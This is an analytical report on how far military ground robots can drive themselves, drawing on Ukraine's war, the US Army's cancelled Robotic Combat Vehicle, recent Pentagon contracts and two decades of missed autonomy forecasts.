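In February 2026, unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine stopped working. Most Russian units went back to radio, and their ground robots regularly lost the signal in low ground. Some soldiers had to go forward with handheld consoles to steer the robots, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*. This is some of the best evidence about autonomy from the war, because an army with software that could drive a robot through a hollow would be unlikely to have sent soldiers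 into the open to steer it.

### The robot that held a crossroads for 45 days

In late 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that a single armed robot had held a position for about six weeks. The robot, a tracked Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, guarded a village intersection that Russian troops kept trying to advance through. The company commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said it did the work of three to six soldiers and was never hit, according to Nasha Niva.

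People controlled the Ukrainian gun robot throughout its defense of a position. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that the operator was about 10 km away. Drones overhead spotted the enemy, and the operator fired the gun. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), nevertheless credits an "AI system" with directly engaging enemy forces. The manufacturer says the robot can set its own course, but Business Insider's *how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russians for 45 straight days* says it is unclear to what extent.

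The accounts also disagree about how much the robot drove. In the account relayed by Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026), it left the position every two days for servicing about 4 km from the front. This took four hours at first, and two after the crew bought more batteries. The Insider reports that the operators sent it out each morning and brought it back each evening. If the drive was 4 km each way, the robot covered roughly 180 km over the 45 days by Charter 97's account and 360 km by The Insider's, not counting moves between firing positions.

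That is a respectable distance for a small machine near the front, and it shows that operators could repeatedly get the robot there and back over a short stretch of ground they knew well. But the case gives no evidence that software chose the route or avoided hazards. If software had done the driving without help, even the lower figure would support an $M$ of 60 km on that route. On the two-day schedule, the robot also spent more than 90 percent of its time at the front, where its main job was to watch and shoot.

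Even the season is uncertain. Washington Technology dates the operation to the summer, the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* dates it to late 2025, and Zinkevych describes fighting in snow. The season matters somewhat for the driving because a village lane is much easier for a tracked vehicle in August than in November mud.

Like the parked robots that kept watch at Fort Irwin, this one did not have to drive itself to be valuable. It kept several soldiers out of a very dangerous place.

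### How reliable a cheap robot has to be

The calculation for scouting aimed at a 90 percent chance of finishing 15 km without help, which requires an $M$ of 142 km. An army that can afford to lose robots may accept much worse odds. Suppose that a robot carries supplies over a distance $d$, that nobody can rescue it if it gets stuck, and that the enemy leaves it alone. If its price is $C$ and the army will accept losing robots worth $L$ on average for each delivery, then the robot needs

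$$M \geq \frac{d}{\ln(1 + L/C)}$$

Washington Technology puts the price of Ukrainian ground robots at $10,000 to $30,000, and this report uses $15,000 for $L$. Ukraine pays about $340,000 in compensation for each fallen soldier, so if soldiers made the run themselves with a 4 to 5 percent risk of one death, the state would expect to pay about $15,000. The true expected cost should be higher, because compensation leaves out everything else a life is worth.

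| Price of the robot | Chance of arriving that it needs | $M$ needed for a 15 km run |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 50% | 22 km |
| $30,000 | 67% | 37 km |
| $1 million | 98.5% | About 1,000 km |

The optimists are therefore right about cheapness, and the effect is large. The million-dollar vehicle has to be more than 45 times as reliable as the cheapest one to be equally worth sending. For a 5 km run, the $15,000 robot needs an $M$ of only about 7 km. The US Army's price cap for its own robots would likewise reduce how reliable they need to be.

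Enemy fire further reduces the value of good driving. If drones destroy half the robots on a route, software that increases a robot's chance of crossing the terrain from 90 to 99 percent raises the share that arrive only from 45 to about 50 percent. A commander might do better to buy more robots instead.

But the sensors and computers that a robot needs to drive itself raise its price. If they double it from $15,000 to $30,000, the required $M$ rises from 22 km to 37 km. Ukrainian firms try to avoid this by selling AI software on compact add-on modules, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes. However, a cheap module may be less able to distinguish a puddle from a pit.

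How expendable a robot is also depends on its load. In November 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion rescued a badly wounded soldier 33 days after his injury, having lost six robots in six failed attempts. The seventh robot travelled 64 km, 37 of them after a mine had damaged a wheel. Losing six robots to save one man was worthwhile, but nobody would put a casualty aboard a machine that fails six times in seven if there were another way out. War on the Rocks suggests judging robots mainly by the hours of human exposure they avoid, which suits supply runs well but works less well for an attack that has to succeed. According to Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against positions near Lyman in the autumn of 2026. Russian drones defeated the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just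 sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, argues that this hardly matters because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands, which may be true of the lost robots but not of the failed attack.

### Testing the two inferences

Optimists infer from Ukraine that imperfect autonomy is already worth having, because war brings demand, data and a tolerance for losses. The demand certainly exists. Defense One (2026) reports that Ukrainians want one operator to control whole fleets, and Tencore's customers are asking for robots that can keep working without a link. Steering the robots also takes a lot of labour. In the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, a soldier says one robot was moving for 88.5 hours in a month over 18 sorties, or nearly five hours per sortie. If that were typical, October's missions would have taken more than 150,000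 hours of driving. Trained crews are scarce too. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, a battalion commander says most brigades have no working specialist unit.

The argument from data is promising but less secure. The Modern War Institute thinks that Ukraine's millions of hours of combat footage could speed up American work by several years. If the average mission was only 5 km long, Ukrainian robots drove more than 150,000 km in October, about 200 times what RACER's buggies covered in three of their field experiments. However, aerial footage is of limited use for teaching a vehicle to drive. Developers would want video from the robot, together with the operator's steering commands and a record of where the robot got stuck. The best data would come from failed missions, which the points scheme gives crews no reason to document.

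Ukrainian forces tolerate losing ground robots, but armies at war do not always do so. The head of a Russian drone developer complains that Russian commanders are afraid to lose their robots and find it easier to risk a soldier.

Imperfect software could already be useful in a modest role, taking over when a robot loses its link. If the link drops in a hollow 500 m wide, software with an $M$ of 5 km would get the robot across 90 percent of the time, and even an $M$ of 1 km would be enough 61 percent of the time. Optimists can fairly claim this benefit, but it is poor evidence that the software could scout alone over 15 km.

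Remote control is enough for many supply runs, but Russia's trouble after losing Starlink and the requests Tencore receives both show that armies would use something better. So when sceptics infer from the tens of thousands of robots run under remote control that autonomy is either not needed yet or not good enough yet, they are wrong about the need.

The second half is stronger, at least for the software the two armies have been able to field, but weaker as a judgment of American companies. Ukraine has mostly bought small, cheap machines, while the Pentagon is pursuing more complex autonomous systems, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*.

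The war in Ukraine is strong evidence against Pat Acox's claim that the technology is already here and only the will to use it is missing. Ukraine has had the will, a desperate shortage of soldiers and more than 280 companies working on ground robots, yet its crews still steer nearly every robot by hand.

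## What cancelled programs and new contracts show

In May 2025 the US Army stopped work on its Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), and sceptics read the decision as evidence against the technology. They can also cite Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options*, which lists the RCV with the failed Future Combat Systems program among "many bumps in the road" for large American ground robots. But the Pentagon has also signed contracts for new robots since 2025, which optimists can cite as evidence for the technology.

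A cancelled program or a new contract is evidence about driving software only if better or worse software would have changed the army's decision. Armies also cancel vehicles because they cost too much or because new leaders want something else, and they sometimes buy vehicles before they know how well the software works.

### Why the Army dropped the RCV

The Congressional Research Service traces the three sizes of RCV to an Army plan of January 2019. A year later the Army chose QinetiQ to build four light prototypes and Textron to build four medium ones. In August 2023 the Army's head of acquisition said the Army would concentrate first on the light version and defer the medium one. By March 2024 the Army planned a single vehicle with some elements of the medium design. It meant to decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip the first unit in fiscal 2028.

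Four teams shared $24.7 million for the first phase of the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) program, and each had to build two prototypes, according to Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* (2025). In early March 2025, companies learned that Textron's Ripsaw M3 had won, but the Army never signed the contract. On 1 May, Major General Glenn Dean, whose office ran the program, told his staff by email that "RCV will stop development".

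On the same day, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll and General Randy George, the chief of staff, published a letter promising to cancel programs that were dated, late, overpriced or difficult to maintain, but it did not mention the RCV. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* cites an unnamed Army source who said that the Army needed robotic combat vehicles but did not want to choose one vendor and "pay almost $3 million per copy". Army leaders had marked the RCV for cutting at about the time Textron won, when they were looking for 8 percent of the budget to move to higher priorities.

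Driscoll also complained about weight, but in the remarks Breaking Defense quotes, he was talking about the M10 Booker, a crewed light tank. He said the Army had wanted something small enough to drop into places its regular tanks couldn't reach, and "got a heavy tank".

None of these explanations mentions driving software, and the same round of cuts hit vehicles with human drivers and other programs that don't depend on off-road autonomy. The Army decided to stop producing Humvees and to keep the Booker out of full-rate production. Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts* reports that the Army also ended work on a helicopter engine and an aerial drone.

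The cancelled RCV was also mainly a remote-controlled vehicle. The Army intended soldiers in nearby crewed vehicles to control it, and only hoped that better software might eventually let one soldier control several.

Still, software may have mattered even though nobody mentioned it, because a more expensive vehicle has to be more reliable. By the earlier formula for expendable robots, a $3 million vehicle needs a mean distance between interventions ($M$) more than four times as long as a $650,000 one for the same average loss per trip. The RCV also tied up soldiers and control vehicles, which added to its cost. An army that trusted the software to bring the vehicle home might have found $3 million easier to accept.

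The timing suggests that software wasn't decisive, though. Dean had complained about the software in June and November 2024. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service asked why the Army planned to choose a single vendor in March when off-road navigation still seemed unsolved. The Army chose Textron anyway. The new pressure that spring came from the budget rather than another bad trial.

Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Appropriations Committee, called the RCV's cancellation "a real mistake", as Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle* reports. Her support for the vehicle is no better evidence of how well it drove than Driscoll's lack of support. The cancellation does support the narrower criticism that five years of prototypes had not produced a vehicle the Army thought was worth the price.

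### A cheaper vehicle and commercial software

Three months later, in August 2025, the Army asked companies about an Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle costing no more than $650,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army shaking up new autonomy initiative, pivoting away from ISVs*. That is less than a quarter of the RCV's reported price. The Army probably wouldn't have asked for more large ground robots so soon if it had concluded they were useless. But it might have asked even with a low opinion of the driving software, since it could steer the cheaper vehicles remotely.

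The Army also seems to have switched from tracks to wheels. Most of the new designs in *AUSA 2026*, Cazalet's (2026) report from the Army association's October exhibition, are flat wheeled platforms that can carry almost any equipment. Cazalet thinks the switch probably has to do with cost, because tracked vehicles are usually more expensive to buy and maintain. Wheels may make the driving harder, because the software will have to find a way round more ditches.

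The Army probably ended the Robotic Technology Kernel, its own driving software, mainly because of the software's quality. Alex Miller gave Breaking Defense only a general reason in December 2025, saying the Army had to stop things that no longer made sense. But even the most optimistic Army leaders had admitted that the Kernel wasn't good enough yet.

The Army was turning to commercial software instead, and had already hired Overland AI to develop the RCV's navigation. Potomac Officers Club's *Army, DIU Tap Overland AI for Robotic Combat Vehicle Prototype Project* describes a 24-month agreement worth up to $18.6 million. The Army's autonomy office has since made this preference a rule. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) says the office will adopt what industry offers, modify it where it can, and develop its own software only "if we must".

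The review of Human Machine Integrated Formations, an effort to put robots into ordinary Army units, is harder to interpret. In autumn 2025 the Army gave AeroVironment a contract for the effort's mission-planning and control software. By December Miller was saying that the contract might not continue, and that Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, would decide in 2026 which parts of the effort were still useful. No decision seems to be public. The reason Miller gave was that some of the work might no longer match the Army's direction, and we can't infer from that whether any robot drove badly. The Army's autonomy office is still pursuing the idea, and its February 2026 overview makes equipping whole formations the top priority.

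### The comparison that keeps changing vehicles

The Army's Unmanned Systems effort (UxS) should have produced some of the best evidence by now. Under the $15.5 million contracts awarded in August 2025, Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI were to fit their software to the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light truck, and soldiers were to evaluate the results in May 2026. John (2025), in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, quotes the project manager, Colonel Ken Bernier, calling the effort an opportunity to assess "the reliability of commercial autonomy", which is what outsiders most need to know about.

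The Army abandoned the truck within a month. A spokesperson cited the "changing technology environment" and said that each company could bring its own vehicle. An industry official gave Breaking Defense other reasons, including deficiencies that made the truck a poor choice for driverless use, possible safety risks and the low value of the contracts. Forterra's share was $4.8 million, or $1.2 million for each of the four trucks that Forterra (2025) had said it would fit with its software.

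All of these reasons, except perhaps safety, concern the truck or the money. A driverless truck can be unsafe because its steering or brakes don't suit computer control, or because the software might drive it into someone. The official did not say which he meant.

By August 2026 the Army had gone back to a single vehicle, this time the Polaris MRZR. Michael Rose of the autonomy office would not tell Breaking Defense why the Army had given up the truck. Using one model makes the companies easier to compare, but the MRZR is a small buggy, so even an excellent result would not show how the software would handle a ten-ton vehicle.

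There seems to be no public account of the soldiers' evaluation due in May 2026. The Army may have postponed it when the vehicle changed, or held it and kept the results private. Postponement seems likelier, because three months later Rose still described a head-to-head comparison as something the Army wanted to get. The silence is weak evidence that the software failed, since the Army and DARPA also leave intervention counts out of accounts of their successes. According to Defense Daily, the original contracts were to run for 16 months, which takes them to the end of December 2026. Unless the Army extended them when it changed the plan, it must soon decide what to do next.

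### What the military is buying

The new contracts differ greatly in size and in how much self-driving they involve.

| Date | Buyer and project | Company | Value | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Army, Sandhills | Forterra | $92.9 million | Robotic breaching systems |
| August 2025 | Army, UxS | Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI | $15.5 million | Driving software on test vehicles |
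| After October 2025 | Army, xTechOverwatch | Overland AI | $2 million | Vehicles for the 1st Cavalry Division |
| June 2026 | Marine Corps, ROGUE-Fires Block 2 | Oshkosh, with Forterra | $92 million | Uncrewed missile launchers, delivered through 2031 |
| June 2026 | Marine Corps, air defence | Overland AI | $19.7 million, later about $25 million | More than a dozen resupply vehicles from early 2027 |
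| August 2026 | Army, infantry resupply | Six companies | Not announced | Prototypes for a trial in early 2027 |
| 2026 | Army, engineer breaching | Four companies | Not announced | Prototypes for clearing obstacles |

The first contract is evidence against reading the RCV's cancellation as a rejection of ground robots in general. In the same month that Army leaders marked the RCV for cutting, the Army committed $92.9 million to breaching systems (EnvZone, *$92.85M Contract for Sandhills Robotic Systems Awarded to Robotic Research Opco*, 2025). That is more than the $84.5 million it had requested to develop the light and medium RCVs in all of fiscal 2022 (Roque, *Pentagon budget 2022*).

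But the Army could want breaching robots even if it doesn't trust them to drive far across country. The contract notice calls them robotic, not autonomous, so soldiers may steer them remotely. A second Sandhills contract followed in July 2026. Trailer/Body Builders' *The charge of the pickup brigade?* reports that Forterra is fitting those systems to Ford F-250 pickups. A pickup is cheap enough to lose in a minefield, but few armies would choose one to keep up with tanks on hilly ground.

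The ROGUE-Fires contract is even weaker evidence of cross-country autonomy. Forterra (2026) calls it the military's first large production award for ground vehicle autonomy, but Oshkosh Defense, which builds the launcher, describes the version in service as "semi-autonomous". Shephard's *New ROGUE-Fires contract moves programme forward* explains that a person can drive it remotely or it can follow a lead vehicle. The new version will have more advanced software, but nobody has yet reported how it drives, so the contract mainly shows that the Marines want uncrewed missile launchers.

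### The Marine Corps contract

Overland AI's contract of June 2026 is much smaller but bears more directly on the dispute, because the company sells vehicles that are meant to find their own way over rough ground. According to Seck, its chief executive, Byron Boots, told reporters that "tech maturity is really there". In DefenseScoop's *Overland AI lands Pentagon contract to produce autonomous ground vehicles*, he says "fully autonomous" means that an operator tells the vehicle where to go and its onboard system makes the decisions needed to get there, although a person can take control. This definition does not specify how often a person has to take over.

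The vehicles will start with an undemanding job, carrying supplies for a mobile air-defence unit whose guns and missiles are mounted on crewed trucks. Boots said they were not meant to replace those trucks, though the Marines might expand their role later. A supply vehicle that works near a crewed unit can often get help when it is stuck, so the purchase could be sensible even if the software needs human help fairly often.

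The source of the money is a further reason for caution. It came from a Pentagon program that helps move promising technology from prototype to production. Nexithon Technologies' *The First Robot Contract* (2026) calls the program a bridge to procurement rather than procurement itself. Accepting a dozen vehicles this way commits the Marine Corps less than giving up something else to pay for them would. *Overland AI Is the First Ground Autonomy Company to Prime a Production Award* (Boots, Bonk and colleagues, 2026) cites the Marines' $1.2 billion request for ground-based air defence in fiscal 2027 as a sign of growing demand. That request covers the whole field, and the contract is equal to about 2 percent of it.

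The vehicles aren't especially cheap either. GeekWire gives the contract's exact value as $19.7 million, so if there are 13 of them, each costs about $1.5 million. That includes software, spares and services, and Boots and colleagues expect the cost to fall as production grows. For now, the price is more than twice the Army's $650,000 cap and about half the reported price of an RCV, which is much heavier.

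In October 2026 the Pentagon added $4.5 million to supply Special Operations Command and the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment. Nexithon Technologies considers the speed of this change more important than its size. The added money shows that more units want the vehicles, and some may have tried earlier models in exercises. But it came months before the first delivery, so it can't reflect how the Marines' new vehicles perform.

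Schlosser (2026), in *Overland AI unveils IBEX, a new autonomous ground vehicle*, identifies the vehicle the Marines chose as the IBEX. It uses the chassis, engine and drivetrain of the Polaris MRZR, carries 2,000 pounds and, according to Nexithon Technologies, can drive itself at more than 35 mph (56 km/h). The Army is using MRZRs for its own comparison, and Overland AI is taking part. The Army's results should therefore apply quite well to the IBEX, and the Marines may soon be able to learn from them how reliable their purchase is.

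The $2 million contract for the 1st Cavalry Division is the smallest in the table, but the Army awarded it after a competition in which soldiers ran the missions. About 40 companies showed their products to the division in October 2025. Overland AI said the event "exposed brittle technology", according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles*. If that is true, some rivals' products were still performing badly in the field in late 2025, which supports the sceptics' view of the industry. The award also suggests that soldiers found Overland AI's vehicles better than most, though it doesn't show how good they were.

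### The choice of jobs

The larger contracts and the newest competitions concentrate on breaching and resupply. John (2026), in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, names six companies chosen in August 2026 to develop robots that carry supplies to the front and casualties back. They include Forterra, Overland AI and the racing company Hendrick's Motorsports. According to the U.S. Army, the breaching project involves Caterpillar, IDV USA, Forterra and Overland AI. Singsit (2026), in *American Rheinmetall to deliver hybrid‑powered UGVs to US Army*, reports that American Rheinmetall won a contract for hybrid-powered vehicles under Project Sustainment, a separate Army supply effort.

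This pattern is more informative than the size of any contract. A breaching robot that covers the last kilometre alone needs an $M$ of about 10 km to have a 90 percent chance of arriving without help. A scout travelling 15 km needs an $M$ of 142 km for the same chance. If the Army thought commercial software was close to the second figure, it would probably be buying robot scouts in similar numbers. Its purchases fit better with software good enough for short trips and for work near soldiers who can help.

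But there are other reasons to begin with these jobs. Breaching is so dangerous for the crew that even a mediocre robot could save lives, and supply robots raise fewer objections than armed ones. The Army is also still pursuing robotic scouting. Miller named reconnaissance among the missions he wanted to automate, and the autonomy office has a team working on reconnaissance and breaching with the 1st Cavalry Division. So the choice of jobs is only modest evidence that the software isn't ready to scout alone.

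Even the contracts for simple jobs don't necessarily require the robots to drive themselves. In both announcements, the Army asks for "beyond-line-of-sight autonomous control", which could mean that a robot finds its own way or that a distant soldier directs much of its movement over a data link. Harper reports that the Pentagon listed autonomous obstacle avoidance as a desired capability for the joint demonstration in North Dakota in October 2026. Vendors who did well might win a prototype contract. Soldiers were to judge the vehicles' usability and overall effectiveness, and a remote-controlled robot could score well on both.

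### Why funding is a poor measure of readiness

The Pentagon often pays for technology that doesn't work yet, which is partly what development money is for. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that even some programs on a route intended for speed were spending development time on immature technology. The 2026 edition still urged the Pentagon to require mature technology. The RCV used the same fast route, so the Army's funding of it through 2024 never showed that its software was ready, and it would be inconsistent to treat the end of that funding as proof that the software had failed.

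Small budgets are equally hard to interpret. UxS, the cavalry contract and the enlarged Marine contract come to about $42 million, half of what the Army requested for the RCV in fiscal 2022 alone. The military may be spending so little because it doubts off-road autonomy, or because companies now pay for much of the development themselves. Overland AI has raised more than $140 million from investors, and Forterra raised $238 million in a single round, about fifteen times the value of UxS. Their software could improve quickly even if the Army spent very little, although investors can also be wrong about a technology.

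The Army is still spending money on ground robots, so the RCV's cancellation alone doesn't show that it has abandoned them. But it hasn't bought a fleet of combat-sized vehicles that drive themselves across country, as one might expect if the technology were as ready as Pat Acox of Forterra believes.

Repeat orders would be better evidence than first orders, because by then soldiers will have used the vehicles for a while and learned how often they get stuck. The Marines should receive their vehicles in early 2027. An Army unit is due to try the infantry resupply robots at about the same time, and the Army will use the unit's feedback to decide whether to put any of them into production.

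## How earlier forecasts turned out, and whether this time differs

Sceptics point out that American officials and experts have been setting dates for robotic ground vehicles since at least 2000, and that most of those dates have passed without the vehicles arriving. Optimists answer that today's software works differently, and that recent forecasts about AI have more often been too cautious than too bold.

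### The goal for 2015 and Future Combat Systems

In the defence authorization for fiscal 2001, the U.S. Congress set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Remote-controlled vehicles counted, so the goal could be met without any that drove themselves, and the total covered only vehicles bought through one program, Future Combat Systems. Congress also reserved $100 million for DARPA's joint work with the services on unmanned combat aircraft and ground vehicles.

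Future Combat Systems was the Army's plan for a lighter force of vehicles, robots and sensors joined by a network. *Report Army Future Combat in Peril Generals Knew All Along* (2004) describes a $92 billion effort to change almost everything about the Army by 2010. According to the National Research Council, the program sought proposals in 2002 for three ground robots: one that a soldier could carry, a one-ton "Mule" for supplies or scouting, and a six-ton armed reconnaissance vehicle.

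According to the 2004 article, Army officials conceded to congressional investigators that the 2010 date was ambitious and that the program had not really been ready for development when it was approved. They had gone ahead to create "irreversible momentum". The date was therefore partly a way of making the program hard to stop, so missing it is weaker evidence about the engineering than missing an honest estimate would be.

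GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in March 2006 that Army leaders had started the program early to help change the Army's culture and thought the risks were manageable. The program had 18 systems then and 14 two years later, when GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) described substantial technical challenges and called 2009 a critical juncture. The cancellations began in 2009 and left no vehicles to count toward the 2015 goal.

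The program's driving software lasted a while longer than its vehicles. GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) describes a package of sensors, processors and software meant to let robots partly drive themselves over remote and difficult terrain. After losing the original vehicles, the Army planned to put the system on a new robot for jobs such as dealing with roadside bombs, but nobody had developed that robot yet. By August 2012 the Army had cancelled the navigation system too. Because the system had no vehicle, its cancellation is weak evidence about how well the software could drive.

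Congress had also wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010. The Air Force missed that goal too, and since aircraft don't have to cross rough ground, difficult terrain can't be the whole explanation for the missed dates.

### The dates that experts set in 2002

The National Research Council made the most careful of the old forecasts, after the Army asked it whether robots could be ready in time for Future Combat Systems. The Army had not decided what its robots should do, so the Council's committee made up four example vehicles and estimated when each could reach technology readiness level (TRL) 6. On this scale of 1 to 9, level 6 means a prototype has been shown in a relevant environment.

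- The Searcher was a small remote-controlled robot for buildings and tunnels, due in fiscal 2005.
- The Donkey would carry supplies for a small unit, either following it or going ahead. It had to avoid obstacles, including holes, at 40 km/h by day or night, and was due in fiscal 2009.
- The Wingman would carry out missions such as scouting without further guidance and avoid obstacles at 100 km/h. It was due in fiscal 2015.
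- The Hunter-Killer was a team of small and medium robots that would find and attack targets, avoid obstacles at 120 km/h and wait in hiding for up to 30 days. It was due in fiscal 2025.

The committee reached these dates by dividing the technology into ten areas, such as perception, planning, communications and power. For each vehicle, it listed what every area would have to provide, compared that with what existed, and estimated when research could fill the gap. The schedules built on one another, so a delay to the Donkey would probably delay the Wingman. The committee allowed nine years for the Hunter-Killer to go from level 2 or 3 to level 5, and eleven more to reach level 6.

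The committee called these the "most optimistic" dates. It assumed that there would be enough money and that every gap would be closed on time, including those it had rated as difficult and risky. It also assumed that the Army would know from the start what it wanted the Hunter-Killer to do, and it left out work on engines, weapons and networks. Reaching TRL 6 also does not mean that an army can use the vehicle. In separate estimates for simpler, entry-level vehicles, the committee added two years for engineering, integration and testing. Yet it also wrote that the Hunter-Killer could join Future Combat Systems in 2025, the same year that it was due to reach TRL 6.

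An Army task force also arrived at 2025 for the most autonomous class of vehicle. The committee's chair and three of its members served on the task force, so the two forecasts were not independent.

The Searcher forecast was easy to meet, since small remote-controlled robots were already in wide use in 2002. No vehicle met the Donkey's description by its forecast date. In 2020, eleven years after the Donkey was due and five years after the Wingman was, DARPA wrote that military software averaged at most 9 km/h over complex off-road ground. RACER's buggies first reached 40 km/h in March 2023, and only as a top speed.

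The Wingman's 100 km/h is more than three times an Abrams tank's average cross-country speed. A much slower robot could be an excellent scout, so the missed date makes progress look worse than it was. The four vehicles that looked for targets together at Fort Knox in October 2026 were recognisably a version of the Hunter-Killer, a year late. But they had satellite images to guide them and fell far short of the committee's full specification.

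The committee's more pessimistic predictions were more accurate. It correctly found no basis in the Army's work for putting highly autonomous vehicles into the first version of Future Combat Systems. The National Research Council also expected that, without progress in areas such as perception, each robot would need four or more people to operate and maintain it. It expected the ratio to approach one to one only from 2025. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Rasch complained of needing four operators for a single robot. The 2024 demonstration at Fort Irwin used five soldiers for two robots, which is a better ratio but excludes mechanics.

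The National Research Council also warned that technology could look advanced in good weather, on known ground, with the difficult obstacles removed and no enemy interference, yet be at a "significantly lower" technology readiness level (TRL) for war. One prototype can therefore have two levels, depending on which environment counts as relevant. In 2023 Byron Boots said that RACER was helping to turn basic research into "a working TRL 5-6 prototype", according to the U.S. Army. In June 2024 a robot in the Army's own evaluation couldn't get down a set of switchbacks. Even if the prototype and the robot had used the same software, it could have been at TRL 5-6 in California's deserts and at a lower level on the Texas hillside where the robot failed.

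### The score

One more forecast isn't due yet. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, told a conference that "perfect" robots would probably arrive in the 2030s, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Next-Gen Vehicle Leader Details Vision For Future Robot Fleet*. The article is undated, but his reference to three sizes of RCV suggests 2019 or soon after. He offered the RCV as the nearer-term solution. The Army later planned to equip a first unit with it in fiscal 2028, but dropped it in 2025. The cancellation doesn't refute his forecast, because he hadn't expected the RCV to be perfect, but nobody can test the forecast until someone defines "perfect".

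| Who | When | What they promised or expected | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 2000 | A third of Future Combat Systems' ground combat vehicles unmanned, with remote control allowed | 2015 | Missed; cancellations began in 2009 |
| Army | By 2002 | Future Combat Systems, including ground robots | 2010 | Missed |
| National Research Council | 2002 | Searcher at TRL 6 | Fiscal 2005 | Probably met, at least for a basic remote-controlled robot |
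| National Research Council | 2002 | Donkey at TRL 6 | Fiscal 2009 | Missed |
| National Research Council | 2002 | Wingman at TRL 6 | Fiscal 2015 | Missed |
| National Research Council | 2002 | Hunter-Killer at TRL 6 | Fiscal 2025 | Missed; DARPA tried a simpler team in October 2026 |
| National Research Council | 2002 | About one soldier per robot | Not before 2025 | Roughly right |
| Coffman | About 2019 | "Perfect" robots | 2030s | Not due yet |

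Five of the six vehicle forecasts that have come due failed. The only vehicle that arrived on time is one that a person steers.

### What the missed dates can't explain

All five forecasts failed, but the failures weren't independent, so the record is closer to two failures than to five. Congress counted only vehicles from Future Combat Systems, and the Council wrote its estimates for the same program and assumed that funding would continue. When the program collapsed, the other plans failed too.

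The missed dates also fit three explanations equally well, so we can't use them to identify what is holding the vehicles back now. If the old programs failed mainly for lack of money, today's investors may have solved the problem. If they failed because the Army kept changing its mind, the problem remains and better software won't fix it. If they failed because the robots couldn't interpret their sensor data, we need to know how much better today's robots do it.

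The argument from past failed forecasts would have sounded just as convincing shortly before a success. If a technology first works after 25 years of failed forecasts, skeptics could have cited 24 years of them the year before.

Sceptics can get a better argument from what the National Research Council said about causes. The Council made perception the Army's top priority and warned that problems with it could stop the whole effort. It said that even a Donkey's software would have to tell which plants the vehicle could push through, and detect water, mud and slopes. Most of those tasks would still challenge a buggy on its kilometre of unmapped ground.

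Clinton Kelly, who sat on the committee, said in AFCEA's *Perception Guides the Future of Automatons* that more computing power could help a robot tell a puddle from a ditch full of water. The Army's evaluators later used the puddle example too. In 2024 Major General Dean reported that sensors still could not always tell a puddle from a cliff. This is stronger evidence than a missed date because it identifies a specific problem that lasted about twenty years, and anyone can test whether it remains.

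### What is different now

Optimists mainly reply that vehicles now learn to see. When Kelly spoke to AFCEA, engineers usually chose the clues that vehicles used to identify objects. He suggested telling objects apart by how they reflected selected bands of infrared light and by changes in contrast across the scene. He thought machines that learned to perceive might be the next breakthrough. The committee saw "significant uncertainty" about how far machine learning would help with problems this complex. The earlier forecasts therefore did not assume the method that most developers use today.

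In one example of the newer approach, Sivaprakasam and colleagues took a large vision model that had already learned general features from other images, left it unchanged, and trained only a small add-on to mark promising ways through the terrain. They trained it with 28,000 samples, a small number for a task as varied as off-road driving.

They also got more training examples from each recorded drive. Software scored the ground near the vehicle from the vehicle's experience, then extended those scores to similar-looking ground in satellite images. A planner could then find many routes the human driver had never taken, and the add-on learned from those as well. The finished robot doesn't need satellite images to drive.

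In their test, the pretrained model was not enough on its own. All four versions of the software appear to have used it, yet the best needed 2 interventions and the worst needed 16. The best version's add-on needed 8 when the researchers trained it by an earlier method, and 6 when they trained it only on routes people had driven. The pretrained model gave them a good start, but much of the gain came from better examples of off-road driving, which are scarce.

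The gain also shrank on unfamiliar ground. On recorded images from the training environment, 43 percent of what the add-on marked as a way through matched hand-made labels. On images from another vehicle in a different environment, 21 percent did. The add-on still beat the alternatives, but the researchers did not drive the second vehicle with it. Retraining in a day, as RACER claims it can do, would help here if trials confirm it.

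Funding has changed at least as much as methods. Kelly complained that spending on military robotics peaked at about $5 million a year, and said that $10 million a year for five years would buy "astounding progress" if one dedicated team stayed together. Overland AI and Forterra alone have since raised more than seven times that $50 million, without adjusting for inflation. They don't spend all of it on perception, but it would now be hard to argue that nobody has funded a serious attempt. If the vehicles still get stuck in 2030, it will be harder to blame a lack of money.

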